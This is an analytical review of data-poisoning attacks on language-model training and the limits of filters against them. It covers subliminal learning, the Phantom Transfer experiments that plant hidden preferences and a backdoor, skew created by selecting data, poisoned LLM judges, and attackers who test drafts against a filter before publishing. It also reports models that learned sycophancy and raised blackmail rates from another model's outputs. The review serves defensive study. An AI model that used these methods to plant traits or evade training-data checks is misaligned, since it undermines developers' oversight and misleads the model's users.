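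Future campaigns may be better designed to pass a coherence check. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans include reference sites that imitate Wikipedia, fake think tanks and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. An expert quoted in the article says the approach is to fill the web with material that cross-references itself. At least three of the imitation encyclopedias existed before their hosting provider blocked them, but the article mostly describes what the company intended to do.

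### Checking against a trusted source

A defender can compare text with a fixed body of knowledge instead of the rest of the corpus, so that poisoned passages don't pass the filter by outnumbering accurate ones. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the best-known test of this approach, the medical-misinformation experiment that AIhub described. The researchers extracted medical claims from text and looked them up in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Together, these figures imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless (a precision of about 80%).

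Alber and colleagues screened the models' answers, not their training data, so their 91.9% is not a detection rate for poisoned documents. Screening answers can catch a false claim whether the model learned it in training or found it in a search. But the check must run on every answer, and it does not correct what the model learned. Using the same check on training data would be harder, because poisoned documents are so rare that precision would fall sharply, and because a corpus varies far more than answers to medical questions.

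The number of poisoned pages makes no difference to a filter that checks claims against a knowledge graph, provided that the attacker cannot edit the graph. A million pages recommending the wrong drug would all fail the same lookup. But the graph's coverage is narrow. A graph of established medicine would have flagged the early papers linking bacteria to ulcers, which turned out to be right, and no graph can check opinions, such as whether Citroën is a good brand. In politics, where the Pravda network operates, people disagree about which sources the reference should include.

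TildeOpen's developers dealt with the network by judging sources instead of claims. They removed sites on public and custom blacklists of disinformation, along with domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and further filtered their Russian-language data by topic. They believe they were the first to use such an approach in training a language model. A blacklist works no matter how many articles a listed site publishes or how well those articles agree. But it cannot catch a site that nobody has identified yet, or an honest-looking blog that repeats the same story.

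## A test in which filters knew what to look for

A filter that checks the meaning of text can find a planted message only if the text expresses it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, a language model picks up a preference from text that never mentions it, because another model with that preference wrote the text. For example, a model told to love owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers. According to Anthropic, this happens only when both models have the same base model, so an attacker would have to know which model the developer would train.

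Draganov and colleagues found a similar effect that also passes between different companies' models, and used it to test defences. They gave some of the defences more information than any real defender would have, including an exact description of the attack, but even these mostly failed.

### The data and the defences

Each dataset was skewed in favor of Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, but looked as though it was meant to train a concise model. It contained about 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning collection, with very short answers. In one dataset, the answer to a request to explain what an API is (it lets programs communicate) was "A software intermediary." None of the datasets openly praised the subject it favored, so the results cover only cases where the skew is hard to detect.

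The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 on this data. They gave each model about 50 versions of "Name your favourite..." and counted how often it named the planted subject. Models trained on clean answers to the same instructions almost never named it.

The paper lists eleven defences, one of which is only a baseline that deletes 10% of the examples at random. Two filters compared how often each word appeared with its frequency in a reference dataset. Two were LLM judges. Another defence had a model paraphrase every answer. Four more turned each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for outliers. The last was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison.

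The word-count filter and the judge each had an ordinary and an informed version. The ordinary judge read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes and removed whatever matched them. The informed judge was told the favoured subject, how the attack worked and what traces of it might look like. The informed word-count filter used a clean version of the same dataset for comparison.

### Known attacks and this one

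Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could catch other attacks. Both ordinary filters found every example that contained a conspicuous trigger word. The informed judge caught every example in a dataset that makes models adopt Hitler's persona, with a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. It also caught every example in a dataset about Israeli dishes, while the informed word-count filter caught none. In a further test, a judge given the code found all 1,035 answers with hidden meanings among an equal number of ordinary ones, with no false alarms.

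The same kinds of filter found very little of the new poison. These are their detection rates on answers written by Gemma 3:

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, ordinary | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Word counts, ordinary | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word counts, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |

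The ordinary word-count filter wrongly removed 3.6% of clean short answers, and the ordinary judge wrongly removed 7.8%. The judge removed a larger share of clean answers than of poisoned ones, so deleting examples at random would have worked better. Its choices had little to do with the attack. In the Catholic dataset, it removed randomly generated passwords and the first digits of a credit card number, while the word-count filter reacted to the formatting of computer code.

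The informed judge flagged some real traces. In the British dataset, it flagged "Tea. Rain." given as two examples of a liquid, the spelling "optimisation", and *y* = *mx* + *c*, the usual form of the equation of a line in British schools (Americans tend to use *b*). In the Stalin dataset, it flagged the password "Vostok77". But it also flagged a forecast of sunshine in Los Angeles as a sign of love for Reagan, and even in the British dataset it left 94% of the examples in place.

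### What the trained models still preferred

The next table shows how often two of the models named the planted subject after each defence. The researchers report classifier results only for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Model and subject | Random deletion | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Classifier trained on poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | – |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | – |
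| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | – |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure rests on about 50 questions, so chance could easily move it by seven points or more. On average, the models named the subject 58% of the time after random deletion, 51% after the informed judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from both defences marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing weakened the preference in seven of the eight cases and cut the average by more than a third. Even so, paraphrasing did not solve the problem, since one model still named Reagan 60% of the time.

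The classifier stopped the attack for Stalin, roughly halved it for Catholicism, weakened it for Reagan and made no difference for the United Kingdom. It was trained on 2,000 examples of each of five kinds of data, four poisoned and one clean, but was only about 30% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. It kept only the examples it classified as clean. If it assigned the five labels equally often, it would discard four fifths of any dataset, including an unpoisoned one.

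The researchers also planted a backdoor, using data that were half clean. The models learned to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, and they still did so when the informed judge had filtered the data or the data had been paraphrased. The reverse backdoor, meant to make models express love for Reagan when Catholicism was mentioned, worked much less well.

Similar trouble can arise without an attacker, since developers often train one model on another's answers. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, trained a small Llama model on 20,000 answers from a Chinese model that often denies facts the Chinese government censors. A classifier found only four answers on sensitive Chinese subjects, and Conmy removed them. In a test, the new model still denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% for the original Llama.

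Stricter filtering did not help much in Conmy's other experiments. When the teacher was a model prone to gloom, combining the verdicts of several judge runs removed about twice as many answers as one run, but the student's score for negative emotion was only slightly lower, at 0.63 instead of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding another 660 answers about China from an honest model worked better, reducing the rate of false denials to about 5%. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that good examples can do more than filtering.

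*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied a different attack. Five of the ten filter settings it tested detected no poison, and an LLM judge caught only 4.1% of it.

### Limits of the test

Every example in the datasets was poisoned, except where Draganov and colleagues say otherwise. This made the test harder for some defences than a real attack might be. The four methods based on embeddings are designed to find a minority of examples that differ from the rest, and these datasets had no clean majority.

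It also means that the results after training are weak evidence of how much a better filter would help, because the strength of this attack depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. If a filter caught 90% of the examples in a wholly poisoned dataset, the remaining 5,200 would still all be poisoned. In a dataset that was 40% poisoned, a filter with 90% detection and 4% false alarms would reduce the share to 6.5%. With 6% detection and the same false alarm rate, it would reduce the share only to 39.5%. The low detection rates are therefore more informative than the results after training.

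Dilution may be a fairly good defence when there is no trigger. The follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that even the most potent poison had no effect when half the examples were clean. The backdoor may have survived in half-clean data because the clean examples lacked its trigger. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen poison, including backdoors learned subliminally, so adding it is not always safe.

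The outcome also depends on how the developer trains the model. Draganov and colleagues trained their Gemma and OLMo models with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes while the original ones stay fixed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) compared this with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. After full fine-tuning, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% when trained with the smallest adapter. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

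Feng and colleagues then tested three of the Phantom Transfer subjects on a smaller Gemma model, and adapters of every size transferred the preference more strongly than full fine-tuning. They saw the same pattern when the bias came only from the selection of existing examples. A filter cannot predict these differences from the documents, because both training methods use the same ones.

All of these experiments concern fine-tuning. The attack depends heavily on the share of the data that is poisoned, so a few such documents in a pretraining corpus may have no effect.

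The planted trait was also mild. A model that calls the United Kingdom its favourite country may still give balanced advice about British politics, and an automated audit that held longer conversations with the models found little difference between them and a clean model. The strength of the preference was hard to predict, as three further models trained on the Reagan data named him 6%, 74% and 96% of the time. Conmy's results suggest that worse traits can transfer, at least between some models. Training on answers from a model that nearly always resorted to blackmail in a test scenario raised another model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts, which seemed the most likely source, made no difference.

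Human readers might do better than the filters. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but did not formally test whether people could spot a pattern. According to Feng and colleagues, a follow-up by Casademunt and colleagues found that people and LLM judges can often identify the preference by reading the data. This need not contradict the low detection rates, because guessing what a whole dataset favours is easier than deciding whether a single example such as "Tea. Rain." is poisoned.

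### What carries the preference

The preference survived even after the informed judge removed revealing examples, such as those with the phrase "forging ahead", which recurred in the pro-Stalin data. This suggests that a few such examples were not the only source of the preference. The exact choice of words doesn't seem to be the only source either, since paraphrasing usually weakened the preference without removing it.

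Draganov and colleagues favour a third possibility. During pretraining, models may learn to associate a subject with certain words, topics and ways of framing things, and many faint associations could add up to a preference. Models from different companies would share these associations because they learn from similar text. In their first post on the effect, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the researchers already acknowledged that it "isn't strictly subliminal" for this reason. The associations would also explain why answers to open-ended requests, which leave more room to choose words, topics and framing, had the strongest effect. In one experiment, 5,000 of these answers made a model name Catholicism more than half the time, while 5,000 answers to moderately open requests did so less than 20% of the time. Conmy also suspects that the filters missed indirect associations, such as those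 between London and rain.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found good evidence for faint associations by examining whole datasets. They turned each answer *a* into an embedding *φ*(*a*) and subtracted the average embedding of clean models' answers to the same question *q*. They then averaged the differences over the dataset *D*:

Φ(*D*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ (*φ*(*a*) − *φ*_clean(*q*))

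Finally, they picked the 20 terms closest to the result from a list of several hundred. When they had a clean version of the model that wrote the poison, at least one of these terms was related to the planted subject in 97% of cases, and the same check falsely matched other subjects in 7%. When they did not know which model had written the poison, the figures were 57% and 11%.

Averaging over many answers can reveal a difference that is too small for a document-level filter to detect. Suppose that poisoned answers score, on average, only 0.02 standard deviations higher than clean ones on some measure. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of clean answers would catch about 5.2% of the poisoned ones, which makes it practically useless. But the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Over 50,000 answers, the same difference amounts to 0.02 × √50,000, or about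 4.5 standard errors, and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Jürß and Liò also used wholly poisoned datasets, each with a single bias, and the signal their method detects would be weaker in mixed data. The method often identifies only a broad category, such as religion, and it cannot distinguish praise from criticism. A developer could use it to flag a suspect dataset, but not to find which answers to remove.

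Faint associations do not explain all the results. Draganov and colleagues also produced data by pushing a model's internal activity towards a favourable view of the subject. The resulting answers were overt, and those in the Catholic version often mentioned God's creation. Yet models trained on them named the subject or something similar at most 26% of the time, and usually less than 20%. It is puzzling that open devotion works less well if faint hints of Catholicism can change a model's preference. The researchers call the result confusing, though they note that other ways of producing such data might work better.

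Subliminal learning in the original sense, between models with the same base, probably has a different cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the student mainly learns a single direction in its internal activity, which has much the same effect as the teacher's instruction to love owls. The meaning of the text seems to matter very little. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu had a biased model write faithful paraphrases of other texts. Training on these paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to it, and by 18.1 when they contradicted it. There would be no grounds for rejecting such paraphrases under a moral or coherence criterion applied to content.

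Two recent studies report progress in finding hidden traits without knowing them in advance. In November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda announced in *GhostBusters* that their method can identify the planted trait in the Phantom Transfer data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies subliminal traits and prevents their transfer without harming the model's performance on its task. All eight of its new fine-tuning tasks transmitted animal preferences even after keyword rules and an LLM judge had screened the data. It remains unclear which features of an individual answer carry a preference in Phantom Transfer, and how small the poisoned share of the data could be and still transfer it.

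## Skew made by selecting among acceptable documents

In the Phantom Transfer experiments, a biased model wrote the poisoned answers. An attacker can also influence a model without writing anything, by choosing which existing documents it learns from. For example, someone could upload a fine-tuning dataset drawn entirely from a respected public collection, but leave out the examples that work against the bias they want the model to learn.

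Suppose a corpus includes 500 newspaper reports of crimes in two towns, Norton and Sutton, which have equal amounts of crime and press coverage. A representative selection would contain about 250 reports from each town, but a skewed one might contain 450 from Norton and 50 from Sutton. A model trained on the skewed selection may learn that Norton is more dangerous, even though every report is true.

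### One document at a time

A document-level filter gives a report about Norton the same score in both corpora. If the filter keeps every report that an honest corpus could contain, it also keeps every report in the skewed one. Even a filter that scored truth, decency and fluency perfectly would remove nothing.

The filter could counter the skew only with a rule that would damage an honest corpus. If it removed eight of every nine reports about Norton, the skewed corpus would have 50 reports about each town, but an honest one would have about 28 about Norton and 250 about Sutton. Someone would have to count the reports to know when to apply the rule, and that count is itself a corpus-level test. The rule would also discard 400 true reports from the skewed corpus without supplying the 200 missing ones about Sutton.

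This argument applies only to documents that an honest corpus would also contain. If the Norton reports all came from a sensationalist website, a filter might remove them for their style. Filters that compare documents with each other are not document-level in this sense, but checking for contradictions would not help here either, because a burglary in Norton doesn't contradict one in Sutton.

### Testing the proportions

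A simple corpus-level test counts the reports and asks how far the count is from what chance would produce. If *n* reports should include a share *p* about Norton and actually include *x*, the distance in standard deviations is

*z* = (*x* − *np*) / √(*np*(1 − *p*))

With *n* = 500 and *p* = ½, the expected count is 250 and one standard deviation is about 11 reports. A count of 450 is 17.9 standard deviations above the expected count, which chance could not plausibly explain. A count of 265 is only 1.3 above, and about one in five corpora selected without bias would be at least that uneven.

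The test is much weaker when the defender does not know which proportion to check. A common threshold is 1.96 standard deviations, which an honest count exceeds 5% of the time. Checking a million proportions at that threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms in an honest corpus. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, the defender must raise the threshold to about 5.5 standard deviations. A defender could easily have a million proportions to check, since 1,400 labels for places, people and companies make nearly a million pairs.

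| Norton reports out of 500 | Standard deviations above 250 | Detected if it is the only comparison | Detected among a million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 1.3 | No | No |
| 290 | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| 320 | 6.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 450 | 17.9 | Yes | Yes |

More data makes small tilts easier to detect. The 53% share in the first row would reach the higher threshold in a corpus of just over 8,000 reports. But the formula assumes that the reports are independent, and news reports rarely are, because one trial can produce ten articles. If all the reports came in groups of ten about the same case, the 500 reports would cover only 50 independent cases. Even the 450 to 50 split would then be only 5.7 standard deviations from an equal split, barely enough to detect among a million comparisons.

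The test also needs a reference distribution. In the example, this came from the assumption that the towns were equal, but there is no agreed figure for what share of articles about a drug company should be critical. A defender who counts the wrong thing will miss the skew. A corpus with 250 reports from each town would pass the test even if all the Norton reports described murders and all the Sutton reports described stolen bicycles.

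### Comparing a selection with its source

Developers who select their own training data can use the pool they selected from as a reference. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) divides an attribute's share of the selected data by its share of the pool. In the skewed corpus, this ratio is 1.8 for Norton and 0.2 for Sutton.

Zeng and colleagues studied ordinary data selection, with no attacker. Developers often fine-tune on only the most useful part of a large collection, which they may choose by training loss, quality score or variety. The researchers applied each of these rules to a pool of about 300,000 instructions and answers, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of selected text. The models were about equally accurate on their tasks, so a developer who tested only accuracy would have missed that they differed sharply in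 how often they refused requests, how long their answers were and how readily they agreed with false statements. The attributes over-represented in the selected text predicted the direction in which the models' behavior changed.

Zeng and colleagues also propose a way to limit the skew, which is to choose the set *S* that maximises

total usefulness of *S* − *ρ* ‖*μ*(*S*) − *μ*(pool)‖²

Here *μ* is the average of the labelled attributes, such as length or refusal, and *ρ* sets how heavily the rule penalises departures from the pool. The full version also rewards variety. The rule protects only the attributes that someone has labelled. It also requires a trustworthy pool, and a developer who downloads a ready-made dataset may not know what whoever compiled it left out.

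### Hidden behaviour in ordinary data

Selection can teach a model something that seems unrelated to the selected text. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) started from a public collection of preference data. Each item has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the model favour responses like the better one. The researchers used a language model to find items that leaned slightly towards a target behaviour, and kept about a tenth of the collection. They removed items openly related to the target.

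Models trained on these subsets mentioned a chosen animal unprompted, answered in a language that none of the examples used, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. Shetty (2026), *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a talk by one of the researchers, includes an example in which a model asked about household budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills. The effects also appeared in models from different families than the model that had scored the data.

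To explain this, the researchers treat each training example as a vector, a list of roughly 10,000 numbers, and each behaviour as a direction in the same space. Most examples are unrelated to a given behaviour but still lean slightly towards or away from it. These leanings mostly cancel out in a random sample but add up in a selected one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leanings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The total for 25,000 random examples would usually be within about 300 of zero. If selection raised the average to just 0.1, the total would be about 2,500, even though the share of examples leaning towards the behaviour would rise only from 50% to 54%. In lecture notes on this work, Syla and Li (2026) conclude that auditors must consider a dataset's aggregate effects as well as its individual examples.

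Other teams have had mixed results with the method. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from the same collection to make models either sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) or misaligned. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait more than training on random pairs did. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that selecting for sycophancy worked on the collection that Aden-Ali and colleagues had used, but did little better than random selection on part of the training data for the open model OLMo 3. In that part, one model had written all the better responses and another all the worse ones. The pairs may have been too alike for selection to work well, since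 Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to work best on varied data.

### A skew that nobody planted

Blank, Ying and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why OLMo 3 had become more sycophantic in ordinary training. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 different ways. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

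The examples did not show this behaviour. Among about 260,000 pairs, the researchers found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and the model did not give up a correct answer under pressure in any of them. The rise came mostly from the part of the data written by only two models, a large one that wrote the better responses and a small one that wrote the worse. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this part alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, the rate was 0.6%. The responses were the same in both cases, so a filter that scored each response separately would have treated the two datasets alike.

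Blank, Ying and colleagues then tried to filter out the sycophancy. Their filter estimated which examples were responsible for a known behaviour, which gave it an advantage over a judge that reads the text. The method had worked well on other behaviours, but here removing as many as 60,000 examples had only a weak effect. They concluded that the signal was spread across the whole dataset. Defenders may therefore have to discard much of the data even when their filter targets a known behaviour.

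### When the pattern has a name

Some harmful collections of harmless documents are much easier to catch. Draganov and colleagues tested the informed judge on the Hitler-persona and Israeli-dishes datasets from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), and it caught every example. But they had told it what to look for, and a judge told to look for "facts about Hitler" can recognise each fact on its own. In a general corpus, the same rule would also remove honest biographies and history books.

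A reader who has not been told the pattern might find it by reading many examples together, as the ordinary judge in the same experiments tried to do. That reader would surely notice that nine tenths of the crime reports concern Norton, but would miss a split of 265 to 235, or thousands of faint leanings that share no obvious theme.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a test that looks for faint leanings without a list of suspects. It searches for the written instruction *s* that would best explain the data, meaning the one that minimises the average loss of a model given that instruction:

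−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *s*)

Each *x*ᵢ is a prompt and *y*ᵢ the response to it. If a model wrote the responses under a hidden instruction, then in theory no other instruction fits them better on average. There are far too many possible instructions to try them all, so the method approximates the search in three steps:

1. Find the list of numbers that, put in place of an instruction, best predicts the data.
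2. Ask the model to repeat its instructions in words, one sentence at a time.
3. Keep the sentences that best predict the data and extend them.

The first test used number sequences from a model told to love a certain animal. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the animal. Seven methods that did not involve having the model put its instructions into words never identified the animal.

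For the selected preference data, the test used a different loss suited to pairs. The team ran it three times on each of five models. An LLM auditor then read each recovered instruction and guessed how training on the data would change a model. For almost every model, at least one run produced an instruction that usually led the auditor to the right trait. One such instruction opened with a request to imagine being "a malevolent AI". On random subsets the auditor's success rate was close to zero, even though a search through so many possible instructions might be expected to find accidental leanings in any dataset.

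This is the best evidence so far that a corpus-level test can work without the defender having to guess what has been skewed. Some of its output is nonsense, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one instruction recovered from the sycophancy data. A single instruction may also capture only a dataset's strongest leaning, and the researchers tested only datasets built to have a hidden effect. The test can also flag harmless data, since it recovered the favourite animal even from datasets that barely changed the models trained on them. Like Jürß and Liò's method, it identifies a suspect dataset, not the examples to delete. If every example is acceptable on its own, the defender would have to reject the dataset or draw a new sample from its source.

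### Harm that takes several documents

A persona assembled from harmless facts is an example of harm that arises only in combination, which Young concedes repeated filtering may make worse. Filtering can increase such combinations' share of the harmful items that remain, but it cannot create new combinations, because it only removes documents. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 openly harmful documents and 1,000 groups of three documents that are harmful only together, and filtering removes 99% of the openly harmful documents and none of the groups. The groups' share of the harmful items rises from 50% to 99%, but their number stays the same and the total falls by almost half.

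The number of combinations can rise if the developer replaces the removed text. Suppose filtering discards a tenth of a corpus and the developer restores its size with more documents like those that passed. Each kind of acceptable document is then about 11% more common, so a combination of one document from each of three kinds can occur in about 37% more ways (1.11³ ≈ 1.37). An attacker who knows that the corpus will go through several rounds of filtering also has a reason to spread harmful material over several documents.

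Young considers adding a rule for judging whether a document would enable harm in combination with other likely content, but expects it to be much harder to apply. Checking every combination directly is infeasible. A billion documents make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and a program that checked a million pairs a second would need almost 16,000 years for the pairs alone.

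## When the filter is compromised or anticipated

In most tests of moral and coherence filters, the attacker cannot influence the filter and does not design the poison to evade it. A determined attacker could corrupt the text from which a filter learns its standard, or find out in advance what the filter accepts and design poison that passes.

### Judges that learn from poisoned text

An LLM judge learns what counts as acceptable from text much like the text it has to screen. Developers also use existing models to choose the data for new ones. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), for example, describes how Qwen2.5-32B rated 700,000 Portuguese documents for educational value and toxicity. The developers trained small classifiers on those ratings, then used the classifiers to filter the corpus for their own models. If poisoned data makes a judge lenient towards some subject, that leniency can affect the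 next model's training data.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much a check for poisoned data weakens when it relies on a model trained on that data, though they used images instead of text. Changing 3% of the labels in a collection of small photographs made a model mistake 94.7% of dogs for cats when a faint pattern covered the picture. To find the changed labels, the researchers compared each image's label with those of the most similar images, using a model to judge similarity. With the model trained on the poisoned labels, the check had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than guessing. It reached 0.967 with an independent model that had never seen the labels, and 0.995 when they retrained the first model on clean labels.

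A loop of this kind can hide errors even without an attacker. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Researchers had used it to label training data, filter pretraining corpora and grade the resulting models. If such a classifier wrongly removes some kind of text, the model cannot learn from that text, and grading the model with the same classifier will not show the loss.

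### Three generations

The damage can grow from one generation to the next. Suppose every new crawl contains 1,000 honest documents about a politician and 1,000 planted ones that praise him dishonestly. The first judge removes 90% of the planted documents and none of the honest ones. A model trained on the remaining text then judges the next crawl, and so on. Suppose also that a judge's detection rate on this subject falls linearly with the planted share of its training text about him, from 90% when none of that text is planted to zero when half of it is.

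| Generation | Planted documents removed | Planted documents left | Planted share of remaining text about him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100 | 9% |
| 2 | 74% | 264 | 21% |
| 3 | 52% | 476 | 32% |

The attacker plants the same number of documents in each generation, but almost five times as many get through in the third as in the first. The judge may still work well on every other subject, in which case its average detection rate would barely change.

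The outcome depends on how strongly the planted text affects the judge. With the invented figures above, the detection rate eventually falls to zero. If reading text that was half planted only halved the detection rate, the rate would settle at about 68%. The strength of the effect in real judges is unknown.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, analysed a related loop, in which users choose their favourite outputs from a model and the developer trains the next model on those. A share *φ* of the users are malicious. If users choose from a large number of outputs, an output with probability *p* in one generation has this probability in the next:

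*p* × [(1 − *φ*) *w*/*w̄* + *φ* *v*/*v̄*]

Here *w* and *v* measure how strongly honest and malicious users favour the output, and *w̄* and *v̄* are the averages over all outputs. Suppose honest users are indifferent, while a fifth of users are malicious and five times as likely to choose outputs that praise the politician as outputs that don't. If outputs praising the politician start at 1% of all outputs, they make up 1.8%, 3.1% and 5.2% in the next three generations. Wei and Zhang also found that when malicious users want the opposite of what honest users want, mixing in real data is not enough to keep the model aligned with honest users' preferences.

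### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to keep using an old judge. If the first judge in the example screened all three crawls, only 100 planted documents would get through each time. Ideally, the judge's training text would date from before the attacker started publishing, though a defender may not know when that was. That text also wouldn't cover recent events, so the judge may flag accurate reports of them as errors.

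Another option is a judge from a separate lineage, one that shares neither training data nor ancestors with the model being trained. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges favour models trained on their own answers or those of a close relative. They trained student models on answers written by two larger models and measured how much each judge favoured its own student, as a percentage of the average win rate from both judges. The bias was 23.6% when the judge had written the student's training data, 8.9% when a different model from the same series had written it, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased would probably not help.

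Judges from different companies may still share blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A separate lineage also does not protect the new model from a biased judge, because a filter selects data, and the subsets that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected affected unrelated models too.

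Developers can also test every new judge on a fixed set of documents that people have labelled. If the set included 200 planted documents about the politician, the number caught would fall from about 180 to about 147 between the first and second generations, too large a drop to be chance. But the test reveals leniency only on the subjects it covers, and the defender does not know which subject the attacker has chosen. Human labels can also help correct a judge. Li and colleagues measured judges' bias towards a related model by comparing errors in its favour with errors against it, using human verdicts as the standard. Changing the prompt did not reduce the bias, but adjusting the scores with a held-out set of examples cut it from 17.8 to 7.3.

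### Attackers who practise

An old judge that never changes is also easier to anticipate. An attacker who can run the filter, or a close copy, can test drafts in private and publish only those that pass. Anyone can do this if the developer has released the filter. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents ordinarily forces an attacker to plant ten times as many. An attacker who tests first only has to write ten times as many drafts, which takes little effort with a language model, and the filter then catches none of the published documents.

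Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that poisoned data designed to evade filters could get past a broad range of them and seriously damage earlier, simpler classifiers.

A filter that does best in ordinary tests can do worst against an attacker who has prepared for it. Dey and Islam's strongest filter compared each image with the average of the class named on its label. When the attacker changed only labels that would pass this filter, it caught 1.4% of the changes, while a cruder filter, which counted how many similar images had a different label, caught 58.5%. The cruder filter is harder to evade because it uses only this count. An attacker who targeted it could find only 5 label changes that would pass, compared with 579 for the stronger filter. A good score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.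 *TraceGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for captioned images, reports good results across 19 attack configurations but lists adaptive attacks among its important remaining limits.

Keeping the filter secret makes it harder for attackers to test their data against it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that outsiders who poison pretraining data cannot control whether the poisoned data survives filtering. They may learn the result only when the developer releases a model, and if the attack has failed, they cannot tell whether the filter was the reason. But insiders can examine the filter, and intruders can steal insiders' access. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario set in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, work out what its filter lets through, and fill public code repositories with such material.

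A secret filter may also be similar to public ones. Koh and colleagues found that most of their attacks still worked when the attacker had guessed wrong about how the defender trained the model, except against the filter based on training loss, which then reduced the damage significantly. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding a filter's faults, since they cannot test it.

A developer could instead keep several filters and choose among them at random. This helps little if the attacker can copy them all and publish only what passes every one. If five filters each passed 10% of poisoned drafts and made independent errors, the attacker would need an average of 100,000 drafts to find one that passed them all. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the attacker would need fewer.

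Dey and Islam tested two filters, each removing 5% of the images, and found that either was better than none, but that using the one the attacker had not prepared for brought no clear benefit. In one case, the unexpected filter caught 45.0% of the changed labels, compared with 28.4% for the expected one. Yet the attack success rates after training were 22.2% with the unexpected filter and 24.2% with the expected one, too close to distinguish with three training runs. When the attacker prepared for the other filter, switching filters raised the attack success rate slightly, from 13.8% to 15.8%.

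Choosing a filter after the attacker's text is fixed looks more promising. An attacker cannot revise a page after an archive has stored it, but a developer can apply a new filter to the stored copy years later. The attacker must then anticipate filters that do not exist yet. Developers lose this advantage if they accept new data shortly before training, as they may with a fine-tuning dataset, or if the new filter was trained on the attacker's text.

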